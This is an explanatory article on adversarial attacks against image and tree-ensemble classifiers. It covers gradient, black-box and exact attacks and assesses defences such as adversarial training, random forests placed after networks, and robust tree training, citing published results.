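# Random forests and test-time augmentation as defences against adversarial attacks on image classifiers

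## What is an adversarial attack on an image classifier?

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a deliberate change to an image, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. The changed image is called an adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2013. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that a single calculation can be enough to produce such an image. The calculation changed a photograph of a panda in a way the eye can't detect, and the image network GoogLeNet classified the result as a gibbon.

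Researchers have proposed defences ever since, and others have quickly broken most of them. One family of defences leaves the trained network unchanged and adds steps before or after it. Some of these use test-time augmentation, which classifies many randomly transformed copies of the image and combines the results. Others put a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, after the network. The augmented random forest (ARF) does both. Judging these defences requires some knowledge of what an attacker computes, which depends on what the network computes.

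### From pixels to a label

A colour image is a list of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255 and usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes that much of this research uses, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, so 3,072 numbers each. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, which multiply them by weights, add them up and apply simple nonlinear functions. Out of the last layer comes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

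$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the highest score. If a network with three classes gives logits of 4, 2 and −1 to cat, dog and ship, the probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 0.6%, and the label is "cat".

Training uses a measure of the network's error called the loss. This is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. The loss for the cat above is 0.13, but it would be 2.3 if the probability were only 10%. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. Training then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

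An attacker can also use backpropagation, keeping the weights fixed and continuing past the first layer to the image itself. This gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which has one number per pixel value. The number is positive where a brighter value would raise the loss and negative where a darker one would.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that invisible changes can flip a label because networks behave in a largely linear way. Take a score that is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. If the attacker moves every value by ε in whichever direction increases the score, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, that is about 96 times $m$. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If all the weights have size $m$ and each direction is chosen by coin toss, the score typically shifts by about $\varepsilon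 m\sqrt{n}$, or 1.7 times $m$.

### How much the attacker may change

Without some limit the attacker could swap the cat for a picture of a dog, so researchers fix a perturbation budget ε: the largest change allowed, measured in a stated norm. Write δ for the list of changes to the pixel values. The two norms that matter most here are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

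The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. A budget of ε = 8/255 in this norm (often rounded to 0.031 in papers) lets every value change by up to 8 steps out of 255 at the same time. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance, which combines the changes over the whole image. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. Changing a single value from fully off to fully on gives an L2 distance of 1, but that change is about 32 times the L∞ budget. A third measure, L0, counts how many pixels have changed.

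*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) acknowledges that none of these distance measures matches human vision well. They are popular because they are precise. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) adds that they matter because a classifier that fails against attacks within such a limit will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker, though withstanding those attacks doesn't show that it would withstand a less restricted one.

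### One step and many steps

The attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). With θ for the network's weights, $x$ for the image, $y$ for its correct label and $L$ for the loss, it is one line:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient (+1, −1, or 0 where the gradient is zero). This suits an L∞ limit, which lets each pixel value change by up to ε regardless of the others, so there is no reason to use less than the full ε even where the gradient is small. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, FGSM with a large ε of 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

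The gradient is only accurate close to the point where the attacker computed it, though, and FGSM commits the whole budget to that one reading. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

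where Π is the projection: it moves any value that has left the permitted region back to the nearest permitted value. In practice that means clipping twice, once to within ε of the original image and once to the valid range of pixel values.

Here is one such step, partway through an attack, on three pixel values. Everything is in units of 1/255, with ε = 8 and α = 3. The gradients are invented.

| | First value | Second value | Third value |
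|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 120 | 60 | 250 |
| After earlier steps | 126 | 55 | 254 |
| Gradient of the loss | +0.90 | +0.02 | +0.30 |
| After adding 3 × sign | 129 | 58 | 257 |
| Range within ε of the original | 112 to 128 | 52 to 68 | 242 to 258 |
| Result of the step | 128 | 58 | 255 |

The first value exceeds the maximum allowed change, so it is set back to 128. The second decreased in earlier steps and now increases by 3 units, even though its gradient is tiny. The third reaches 257, which is within the allowed change, but pixel values cannot exceed 255, so it is set to 255.

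Nobody can check every change within the budget, so we can't be certain that PGD finds the worst one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better. PGD's many steps can make it much stronger than FGSM, which takes only one. In *Simple Post-Training Robustness using Test Time Augmentations and Random Forest*, the 2024 conference paper on the augmented random forest, Cohen and Giryes tested both attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network with ε = 0.031. The network still classified 55.28% of the images correctly after FGSM, but none after 100 steps of PGD. Testing a defence only against FGSM therefore gives very little evidence that it works.

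### Any wrong answer, or a particular one

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any class other than the correct one. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs one specific wrong class $t$. The formulas are the same except that the attacker measures the loss against $t$ instead of $y$ and subtracts the gradient term instead of adding it, which moves the image towards class $t$.

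Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones, and the difficulty depends heavily on the target. A picture of a cat may lie close to "dog" and far from "ship". Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest L2 change that would move an MNIST image into a given class. The average was 1.94 for the easiest wrong class, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest. An attacker with a random target therefore needs nearly twice the distortion of one who accepts the nearest class, and with a fixed limit on distortion, many random-target attacks will fail on images where an untargeted attack would succeed. Untargeted attacks are therefore the harder test for a defence, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

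Cohen and Giryes gave most of their attacks a random target, which matters for interpreting the ARF results. Carlini and colleagues point out that running a targeted attack once for every wrong class sometimes works better than a single untargeted run. Trying every wrong class is also a much stronger attack than trying one at random.

### Other standard attacks

FGSM and PGD keep the change to the image within a fixed limit. The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier output the target class. It does this by minimising the size of the change plus a penalty that falls to zero once the target class has the highest logit. DeepFool, an untargeted attack, also looks for a small L2 change. It treats the network as linear, steps towards the nearest boundary between classes, and repeats until the label changes. JSMA (the Jacobian-based saliency map attack)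 changes as few pixels as possible, picking the ones with the most influence on the target class in each round.

Two further attacks need no gradients. Square makes random square-shaped changes to the image and keeps those that move the classifier's scores towards a misclassification. Boundary uses only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves along the class boundary towards the original image. AutoAttack combines four attacks, including Square, and needs no hand-tuning. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

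Success rate is not very informative for attacks that have no limit on distortion, such as C&W and DeepFool in their usual L2 form, because any such attack should succeed eventually. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting how much distortion the attack needed.

### What the attacker knows, and how to keep score

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the scores or just the label that the system returns. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, which in this literature usually means knowing the network but not the defence around it.

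An attack is adaptive if it takes the defence into account, and non-adaptive if it is computed on the bare network by someone who ignores the defence or doesn't know about it. Even a black-box attack can be adaptive. Cohen and Giryes ran the Square attack against the bare network, and then against the complete system, including the forest.

Carlini and colleagues argue that a defender should assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. They see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence, and consider surviving such attackers a bare minimum. They allow the defence some secrets, provided that these are easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image meet both conditions. For example, the attacker may know that the system rotates every image by a random angle, and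 know the range of angles, but not know which angle comes next.

Two numbers summarise the outcome of an attack. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the system still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack achieves its goal. For targeted attacks, the two need not add up to 100%. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), an attack on a supposedly robust network produced the attacker's chosen class on 98.6% of images, while the network still classified 0.6% correctly. The remaining 0.8% were assigned to some third class, so they count as classification errors but not as attack successes.

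Robust accuracy is measured against the attacks someone ran, and a better attack can only lower it. When there are several attacks, the fair method is to count an image as correct only if the classifier gets it right under all of them. If two attacks each break 30 images out of 100, and 10 of those images are the same, each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 70%. An attacker who can use both breaks 50 images, which lowers the accuracy to 50%.

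### Adversarial training and its price

The most established defence changes the training itself. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples as it goes and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues state it as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is an attack, which they carry out with PGD. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on whatever the attack finds.

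Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried training on FGSM examples with MNIST, which cut the error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on random noise of the same size. The error stayed between 86% and 91%, so the gain came from the deliberate direction of the changes. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used PGD to generate the training examples and reached a robust accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10.

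TRADES and VAT (virtual adversarial training) are two variants often discussed alongside the augmented random forest. TRADES adds a term to the loss that penalises changes in the network's output within the ε-ball around each image, and a parameter sets the balance between ordinary accuracy and robustness. VAT uses a similar penalty to smooth the network's output in a small neighbourhood of each image.

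Adversarial training takes longer than ordinary training because every step includes an attack. It also usually lowers accuracy on clean images. In Cohen and Giryes's experiments on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network reached 94.92% accuracy on clean images, while one trained with TRADES reached 86.64%. Finally, the owner has to retrain the network, which requires the original training data. Someone who bought or downloaded a finished network may not have that data, or may not be allowed to use it for privacy or ownership reasons.

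A defence that can be added to an already trained network is therefore appealing. Test-time augmentation on its own needs no training data. The augmented random forest needs some labelled images to train the forest (7,500 in the CIFAR-10 experiments) but does not change the network's weights. It works with any classifier that outputs logits, including one that has already been adversarially trained.

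### Gradient masking

Most strong attacks use gradients to find adversarial examples, so a defence can appear effective if it makes the gradients useless or unavailable, even though the adversarial examples still exist. This is called gradient masking. It can be unintentional, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats it as a property that networks have to varying degrees.

The classic case is defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first and seemed to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes a way around it, which is to train a substitute network to imitate the defended one, attack the substitute, and use the resulting images against the defended network. FGSM failed when applied directly to the distilled network but succeeded through a substitute.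 Carlini and Wagner then attacked distilled networks directly, with a success rate of 100%, by choosing a better objective for the attack.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. Their attacks completely overcame six of the seven and partly overcame the other. Their methods included averaging gradients over many random draws (expectation over transformation, EOT) and using a differentiable substitute when computing gradients (backward-pass differentiable approximation, BPDA).

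### How a random forest works, and why it has no useful gradient

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of comparisons. Each comparison checks whether a single feature, such as the logit for "cat", is above a threshold, and the result determines which comparison comes next. Every path ends at a leaf labelled with a class.

To train a tree, the algorithm tries out many inputs and thresholds and keeps the split that separates the classes best. A common yardstick is Gini impurity, the probability that two examples drawn at random from a group (putting the first back before drawing the second) belong to different classes:

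$$G = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the group. A group of five cat images and five dog images has $G = 1 - (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5$. One candidate split puts four cats and one dog on the left, and one cat and four dogs on the right. Each side has an impurity of $1 - (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32$, so the weighted average is also 0.32. Another candidate puts five cats and three dogs on the left, and two dogs on the right. The right side is pure, but the left has an impurity of about 0.47, so the average weighted by group size is 0.375. The algorithm chooses the first split because its average is lower, then repeats the search within each side until the groups are pure or it reaches a preset limit.

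A single tree tends to fit noise in its training data. A random forest trains many trees, each on a random sample of the examples, and combines their votes. Each split in a tree is usually chosen from a random subset of the inputs. Cohen and Giryes use 1,000 trees.

The output of a tree is a step function. Suppose a tree compares the cat logit with a threshold of 2.0, and the logit is 2.37. Lowering the logit to 2.36 or 2.01 doesn't change the output, but lowering it below 2.0 switches the path and may change the class. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the thresholds. With 1,000 trees the steps are smaller, a thousandth of the vote each, but the slope between them is still zero. When the forest sits behind a network, the chain rule multiplies the network's gradient by that zero, so the attacker gets a gradient of zero. FGSM would return the original image, since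 the sign of zero is zero.

A random forest therefore masks gradients by construction, whatever else it may contribute. In principle, an attacker can still use the substitute method against it. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* includes a test on a single decision tree trained on MNIST, which was the hardest model to copy. A neural substitute agreed with the tree on 62.75% of test images, compared with 78% to 82% for the four other kinds of classifier.

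## Does putting a random forest after a network stop attacks?

A random forest placed after a network stops attacks that need a gradient through the forest, but at least one other attack works about as well with the forest as without it.

In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forest*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2019) proposed the forest as a defence in its own right. Athalye and colleagues had recently shown that attackers could approximate the gradients that other defences hid. Ding and colleagues argued that a forest has no gradient to approximate. They replaced the last layers of three trained networks with forests, and the success rate of a strong white-box attack fell from 100% to 0%.

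### How the hybrid is built

The owner first trains an ordinary network, then removes its last few layers and trains a forest on the activations (the outputs of the last remaining layer). The network turns pixels into useful features, and the forest uses them to classify the image.

The simplest place for the forest is just before the network's final layer, but Ding and colleagues found that this worked poorly. An adversarial change is tiny in the pixels and grows as it passes through the layers, so they looked for the point where it grows most. They took $M$ images, made an adversarial version of each with the C&W attack, and ran both versions through the network. Write $a_i^{(k)}$ for the activations of clean image $i$ at layer $k$, and $\tilde a_i^{(k)}$ for those of its attacked version. The average relative L2 distance at layer $k$ is

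$$D_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\|a_i^{(k)}-\tilde a_i^{(k)}\|_2}{\|a_i^{(k)}\|_2}$$

A value of 0.17 means the attack has shifted the activations by 17% of their length. In AlexNet, a fairly small image network, the values over eight layers were 0.01, 0.03, 0.08, 0.17, 0.17, 0.43, 0.50 and 0.62. The biggest jump comes at the sixth layer, so the team kept the first five and gave the forest activations that the attack had not yet distorted much.

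The rule leaves some room for judgement. In VGG-16, a deeper network, the distance rises from 0.14 to 0.29 at the seventh layer and then to 0.43 at the eighth. Ding and colleagues grew the forest from the eighth layer, which gave 90.6% accuracy on clean images, compared with 93.5% for the original network. Starting one layer earlier made the hybrid harder to attack but lowered its accuracy to 84.4%.

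Each tree chooses its splits by Gini impurity. The hybrid's probability for class $j$ is the average over all $H$ trees,

$$P(j \mid x) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} P_h\big(j \mid F(x)\big)$$

where $F(x)$ stands for the activations at the cut. The largest forests had 300 trees with up to 10,000 nodes each. Size helped in both respects. On AlexNet, a forest of 10 trees with 100 nodes each classified 74.2% of clean images correctly, and 10.7% of the adversarial examples made on the original network also fooled the hybrid. With the largest forest the figures were 82.7% and 4.8%.

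### What the attacks achieved

For most attacks, Ding and colleagues took 1,000 test images that the classifier got right, tried each of the nine wrong classes as the target, and averaged the success rates. The substitute attack was untargeted. AlexNet and VGG-16 classified CIFAR-10 images, and a smaller network classified MNIST digits. Each cell gives the figure for the original network, then for the hybrid.

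| | AlexNet | VGG-16 | MNIST network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 83.4% → 82.7% | 93.5% → 90.6% | 99.2% → 98.4% |
| Success of C&W, run directly | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Success of C&W examples made on the original network | 100% → 4.8% | 100% → 9.7% | 100% → 4.4% |
| Success of ZOO, which estimates gradients | 89.7% → 5.4% | 86.8% → 3.6% | 98.9% → 0.9% |
| Success of the substitute attack (ε = 0.1; 0.4 on MNIST) | 47.2% → 44.9% | 70.3% → 69.7% | 45.7% → 43.1% |

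The second row shows 0% because the attack had no gradient to follow. It would show 0% even if every image had an adversarial example one brightness step away.

The transfer test in the third row is better evidence, because the attacker had a working gradient from the original network, and few of the resulting examples fooled the hybrid. But the test was easy to pass. The C&W attack has a setting, κ, for the margin by which the target's logit must exceed the others, and Ding and colleagues set it to zero. The attack then stops as soon as the original network barely favours the target class, so a small difference in the hybrid's boundary is enough to undo it. They also counted only hits on the chosen target, so an example meant to turn a cat into a ship counted as a failed attack if the hybrid classified it as a dog.

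Comparing the forest with another new classifier on the same activations, such as a few freshly trained neural layers, would also have helped. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the forest and how much from replacing the layers the attacker had used.

The position of the forest matters a great deal. When Ding and colleagues put it near the output instead, 36.9% of the transferred examples succeeded on AlexNet and 57.3% on VGG-16. This makes sense because the network has done most of the classifying by then. The activations for an attacked image of a cat already look like those for a ship, so a forest trained to recognise ships from such activations will classify the image as a ship. (Cohen and Giryes put their forest even later, on the logits, but train it on the logits of many transformed copies of each image.) Even a small shift within one layer made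 a difference. On AlexNet, 4.8% of the examples transferred when the forest came right after the activation function, compared with 10.6% to 10.9% when it came after the neighbouring convolution, pooling or batch normalisation.

The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against the defence. The substitute attack runs FGSM on an imitation of its target, so it needs no gradient from the target. On CIFAR-10 the substitutes were poor, with accuracies between 40% and 46%, yet their adversarial examples fooled the hybrids almost as often as the plain networks. This attack used a budget of 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255. At 0.03 it was weak against every model, and the forest made no real difference. The success rate was 19.2% on plain AlexNet and 19.8% on its hybrid, and 13.1% on plain VGG-16 and 12.5% on its hybrid.

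Transfer attacks on forests have since become routine. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes making FGSM and PGD examples on a neural network and feeding them to a random forest. The reasoning is that models trained on similar data tend to divide the input space in similar ways, even if one uses smooth functions and the other uses thresholds.

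### Why estimating the gradient fails too

ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation) is a black-box attack that estimates the gradient by finite differences. It changes one input value by a small amount $h$, checks how much the loss changes, and divides:

$$\hat g_j = \frac{L(x + h\,e_j) - L(x)}{h}$$

Here $e_j$ is a change of one unit in value $j$ alone. On a neural network this gives nearly the same answer as backpropagation but takes many queries. Ding and colleagues ran ZOO for 15,000 iterations against their CIFAR-10 hybrids, ten times as many as against the plain networks, and it still failed.

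An example with three trees shows why. The trees take two inputs, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and each votes "cat" or "dog". Tree A votes "cat" if $z_1 > 1.8$, tree B if $z_1 > 1.5$, and tree C if $z_2 < 1.3$. The attacker starts with the input (2.0, 1.0).

| Input | Tree A | Tree B | Tree C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.0, 1.0) | cat | cat | cat | cat, 3 to 0 |
| (1.9, 1.0) | cat | cat | cat | cat, 3 to 0 |
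| (2.1, 1.0) | cat | cat | cat | cat, 3 to 0 |
| (2.0, 0.9) | cat | cat | cat | cat, 3 to 0 |
| (2.0, 1.1) | cat | cat | cat | cat, 3 to 0 |
| (1.7, 1.3) | dog | cat | dog | dog, 2 to 1 |

With $h = 0.1$, every finite difference is zero, even though moving each input by 0.3 flips the vote. An attacker who relies on finite differences would wrongly conclude that no attack will work. More queries don't help, because they return the same zero.

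A larger $h$ would help the attacker a little. Lowering $z_1$ by 0.25 changes tree A's vote, so the attacker learns that lowering $z_1$ is useful. But the estimated slope then depends on the step size and on which thresholds are nearby. In a forest of 300 trees, a small step will occasionally cross a threshold and shift the average by, say, 1/300. With an $h$ of 0.0001, that gives an estimated slope of about 33, while a step that crosses no threshold gives exactly zero. The attacker can't tell from either number how far away the next threshold is.

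Random search doesn't have this problem. Suppose an attacker randomly adds or subtracts 0.3 in each coordinate. One of the four combinations (lower $z_1$, raise $z_2$) flips the label at once. Two others each take one vote away from "cat", which an attacker who sees the scores can notice and build on. The fourth achieves nothing. The Square attack works roughly this way.

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, compared the two approaches on tree models that detect phishing sites and network intrusions. They tested random forests and XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, which it builds one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. Their measure is the average accuracy over all perturbation budgets from zero to a maximum:

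$$RI = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

The maximum was 0.3 standard deviations per feature. UNSW-NB15 is a collection of network traffic records. HopSkipJump is an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels. It finds the class boundary by binary search, then samples random points to choose which direction to move.

| | Accuracy without attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square |
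|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Phishing, XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15, random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15, XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |

Square brings XGBoost's average accuracy on phishing sites down to 36%, but a test with ZOO alone would suggest that the model is almost impossible to attack. ZOO had more queries, about 980 per example at each budget on the phishing data, against 150 for Square. When Rajhans and Khawarev let ZOO take up to 200 steps instead of 20, the result for XGBoost on phishing did not change, while the random forest's score fell slightly, from 0.843 to 0.820. They attribute this drop to the averaging of many trees, which makes a forest's output a little smoother.

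These are single runs on tabular data, not images, and the random forest on phishing data held up fairly well against every attack. I would put more weight on how much accuracy varies within a row. For the random forest on UNSW-NB15, average accuracy was 84% under one attack and 18% under another, so a good result against one black-box attack is very weak evidence of how the model will do against the next.

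### Finding the smallest change exactly

An attacker who has a copy of the forest can do much better than random search. A forest divides its input space into finitely many boxes, and its output is constant inside each one. The attacker can therefore find the smallest successful attack by searching for the nearest box where the trees' majority vote is different.

In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) turned this search into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve such problems and prove that no better solution exists.

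Their method works as follows on the three trees. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be 1 if trees A, B and C vote "cat" and 0 if they vote "dog". A value above 1.8 is also above 1.5, so A can't vote "cat" unless B does, which gives the constraint $a \le b$. The attack succeeds if at most one tree votes "cat". For the objective, take the squared L2 distance. Flipping A means lowering $z_1$ by 0.2, which costs 0.04. Flipping B as well means lowering it by 0.5 in total, which costs 0.25, or 0.21 more. Flipping C means raising $z_2$ by 0.3, which costs 0.09. The whole problem is

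$$\min_{a,b,c \in \{0,1\}}\; 0.04(1-a) + 0.21(1-b) + 0.09(1-c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a \le b, \quad a+b+c \le 1$$

The best solution, calculated without gradients, flips A and C by moving the input to (1.8, 1.3). This is a squared L2 distance of 0.13, or a distance of about 0.36. Flipping A and B through $z_1$ alone would require a squared distance of 0.25, or a distance of 0.5.

Real trees make several comparisons in a row, so Kantchelian and colleagues add a variable for every leaf. Constraints ensure that each tree has exactly one active leaf and that every comparison on the path to it has the matching outcome. The program's size grows in proportion to the forest's, but solving it can take very long. They proved that merely finding an input with the opposite label is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their proof turns each clause of a logical formula into a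 small tree that outputs 1 if the clause holds and a large negative number if it doesn't. The sum of the trees' outputs is positive only when every clause holds, so an attacker who could always find such an input quickly could also solve any such formula quickly.

A solver could handle the forests that people actually train. Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven kinds of model to tell handwritten 2s from 6s in MNIST, then measured the smallest change needed to evade each model for 100 images. The random forest had 80 trees and an error rate of 0.20%, slightly better than the neural network's 0.25%. But the forest and the boosted trees were the least robust under every norm they tried (L0, L1, L2 and L∞). The comparison is a little unfair to the trees, because the solver found the true minimum for them, while the team had to use gradient descent for the neural network and may have missed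 smaller changes. That affects the ranking, but not the finding that negligible L1 and L2 changes made the forest misclassify images.

Single trees can be even more vulnerable. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) reports attacks on many small, individual decision trees, using three datasets with yes-or-no features. Flipping one feature per example cut accuracy by at least 60% for every tree except one. Attacking a forest is harder because the attacker has to change enough trees' votes to overturn the majority, but the MNIST results suggest that it is often not much harder.

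Ding and colleagues knew of this attack but did not run it, because it handles regression trees while they used classification trees, and because they thought adversarial training could easily deal with it. Neither reason is convincing. A regression tree has a number at each leaf, and a classification tree's probability for a class is also such a number, so the attack carries over. Kantchelian and colleagues attacked an ordinary random forest classifier, and they also tried adversarial training, adding more than 11 million altered images during boosting. This made the model much harder to fool by changing a few pixels, but easier to fool with small changes as measured by the L1, L2 and L∞ norms.

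### Moving from leaf to leaf

The exact method can take minutes per image on a large model. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) presents a much faster approximation. It describes an input by its leaf tuple, the list of leaves it reaches, one per tree. The attack starts from an input that the forest already misclassifies. It then looks at all the leaf tuples that differ from the current one in a single tree, keeps those that are still misclassified, and moves to the one closest to the original input. It repeats this until no such move brings it closer.

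Suppose the attacker of the three trees starts at (1.4, 1.5), where all three vote "dog". The nearest point to the original input with the same votes is (1.5, 1.3), at an L2 distance of 0.58. Changing only B's vote back to "cat" allows $z_1$ to rise to 1.8, which shortens the distance to 0.36. Changing only C's vote back shortens it to 0.5. Changing only A's is impossible, since $z_1$ can't be above 1.8 and below 1.5 at once. The attacker therefore changes B's vote. Changing another vote back to "cat" would restore the correct label, so the search ends there, in this case at the exact minimum distance.

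On real forests, the leaf attack gets very close to that minimum. For a forest of 400 trees trained on MNIST, its average L∞ change was 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1, or between two and three brightness steps out of 255, while the exact minimum averaged 0.009. The leaf attack took 0.056 seconds per image and the exact method took 21.4 seconds. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the average change was 0.036 for the leaf attack and 0.032 for the exact method. The FGSM attack on MNIST networks described earlier used a budget of 0.25.

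Zhang and colleagues also tested attacks that use only the predicted label, on boosted trees. On MNIST, the exact minimum perturbation averaged 0.014. HopSkipJump needed 0.117, about 8 times as much, and Sign-OPT needed 0.195, about 14 times as much. Both attacks try to improve an adversarial example by moving along the class boundary in small steps. With trees, the boundary is made of flat pieces that meet at corners, so reaching a closer point may require first moving further from the original image. The attack then gets stuck, while the leaf attack can jump directly to the next box.

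The last of Ding and colleagues' tests used the Boundary attack, which also uses only labels. It always produces an adversarial example, so they compared the L2 distances between these examples and the original images. The hybrid seemed slightly harder to attack on AlexNet (5.87 against 4.58), about equal on VGG-16 (5.74 against 5.66), and easier to attack on MNIST (11.1 against 16.6). But they used only 100 images and stopped after 100 steps, with 5 trial directions per step where the original attack used 10. Distances after so few steps mostly reflect how fast the attack approached the original image, not how far away the nearest adversarial example is.

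Ding and colleagues also consider the attack's longer running time an advantage of the hybrid. On MNIST, the attack took 5,500 seconds instead of less than one. A slow classifier delays an attacker who has to query it, but it also delays legitimate users, and an attacker with a copy of the forest can run it on faster software.

### From a forest on pixels to a forest behind a network

The tree attacks above change the forest's inputs directly. In a hybrid, those inputs are activations, and the attacker can change only pixels. Even if a box is nearby in activation space, there may be no small change to the image that reaches it. The tiny distances for MNIST forests therefore don't apply to the hybrid, which could be considerably more robust than a forest that takes raw pixels as input.

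The layers before the cut are still an ordinary network, however, so backpropagation still works on them. An attacker who has the whole system could pick a box in which the forest outputs the wrong class, then use gradients to change the image until its activations land in that box. More simply, the attacker could push the cat's activations towards those of a real photograph of a ship. Neither attack requires differentiating the forest. Ding and colleagues tried neither, so their results don't show how robust the hybrid is against an attacker who plans for it. An attacker could also train a neural network to imitate the forest and attack through the imitation, as Cohen and Giryes later did to test their own defence.

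### Training the trees to withstand attack

Trees can be made robust in a way that doesn't depend on hiding anything. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, changed how a tree chooses its splits. Ordinary training picks the split with the best score on the training data. Robust training picks the split with the best score after an attacker has moved every example by up to ε in the most harmful direction:

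$$j^*, \eta^* = \arg\max_{j,\,\eta}\; \min_{\|x_i' - x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} S(j, \eta, \{x_i'\})$$

Here $j$ is the feature, $\eta$ is the threshold and $S$ is the score, which is higher for better splits. Only examples within ε of the threshold can change sides.

In the earlier example of Gini impurity, the better split of five cats and five dogs put four cats and one dog on the left, and one cat and four dogs on the right, with an impurity of 0.32. If two of the cats on the left and two of the dogs on the right lie within ε of the threshold, the attacker can move one cat to the right and two dogs to the left. That leaves three of each on the left and two of each on the right, so the impurity rises to 0.5 and the split is useless. The other candidate split, with five cats and three dogs on one side and two dogs on the other, had an impurity of 0.375. If no examples lie near its threshold,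 its impurity stays the same under attack, so robust training selects it.

Checking every combination of moves would take far too long. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues compute the score in only four cases and use the worst: the borderline examples all stay where they are, all go left, all go right, or swap sides.

On MNIST, this raised the average L∞ change needed to fool a model of 200 boosted trees from 0.072 to 0.373, while accuracy stayed at 98.0%. Those distances come from a label-only attack, which tends to overstate robustness, but the exact minimum change also rose, from 0.064 to 0.315, on the task of telling 2s from 6s. Zhang and colleagues later applied the exact method to MNIST models with all ten digits and found an average minimum of 0.014 for ordinary boosted trees and 0.270 for robust ones. No attack can succeed with a change smaller than the exact minimum, so these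 results are much stronger evidence of robustness than a low success rate for ZOO.

The benefit varies between datasets. On cod-rna, a collection of genetic data, the exact minimum rose only from 0.034 to 0.054, while accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%. Chen and colleagues also tested random forests on three datasets and report significant improvements.

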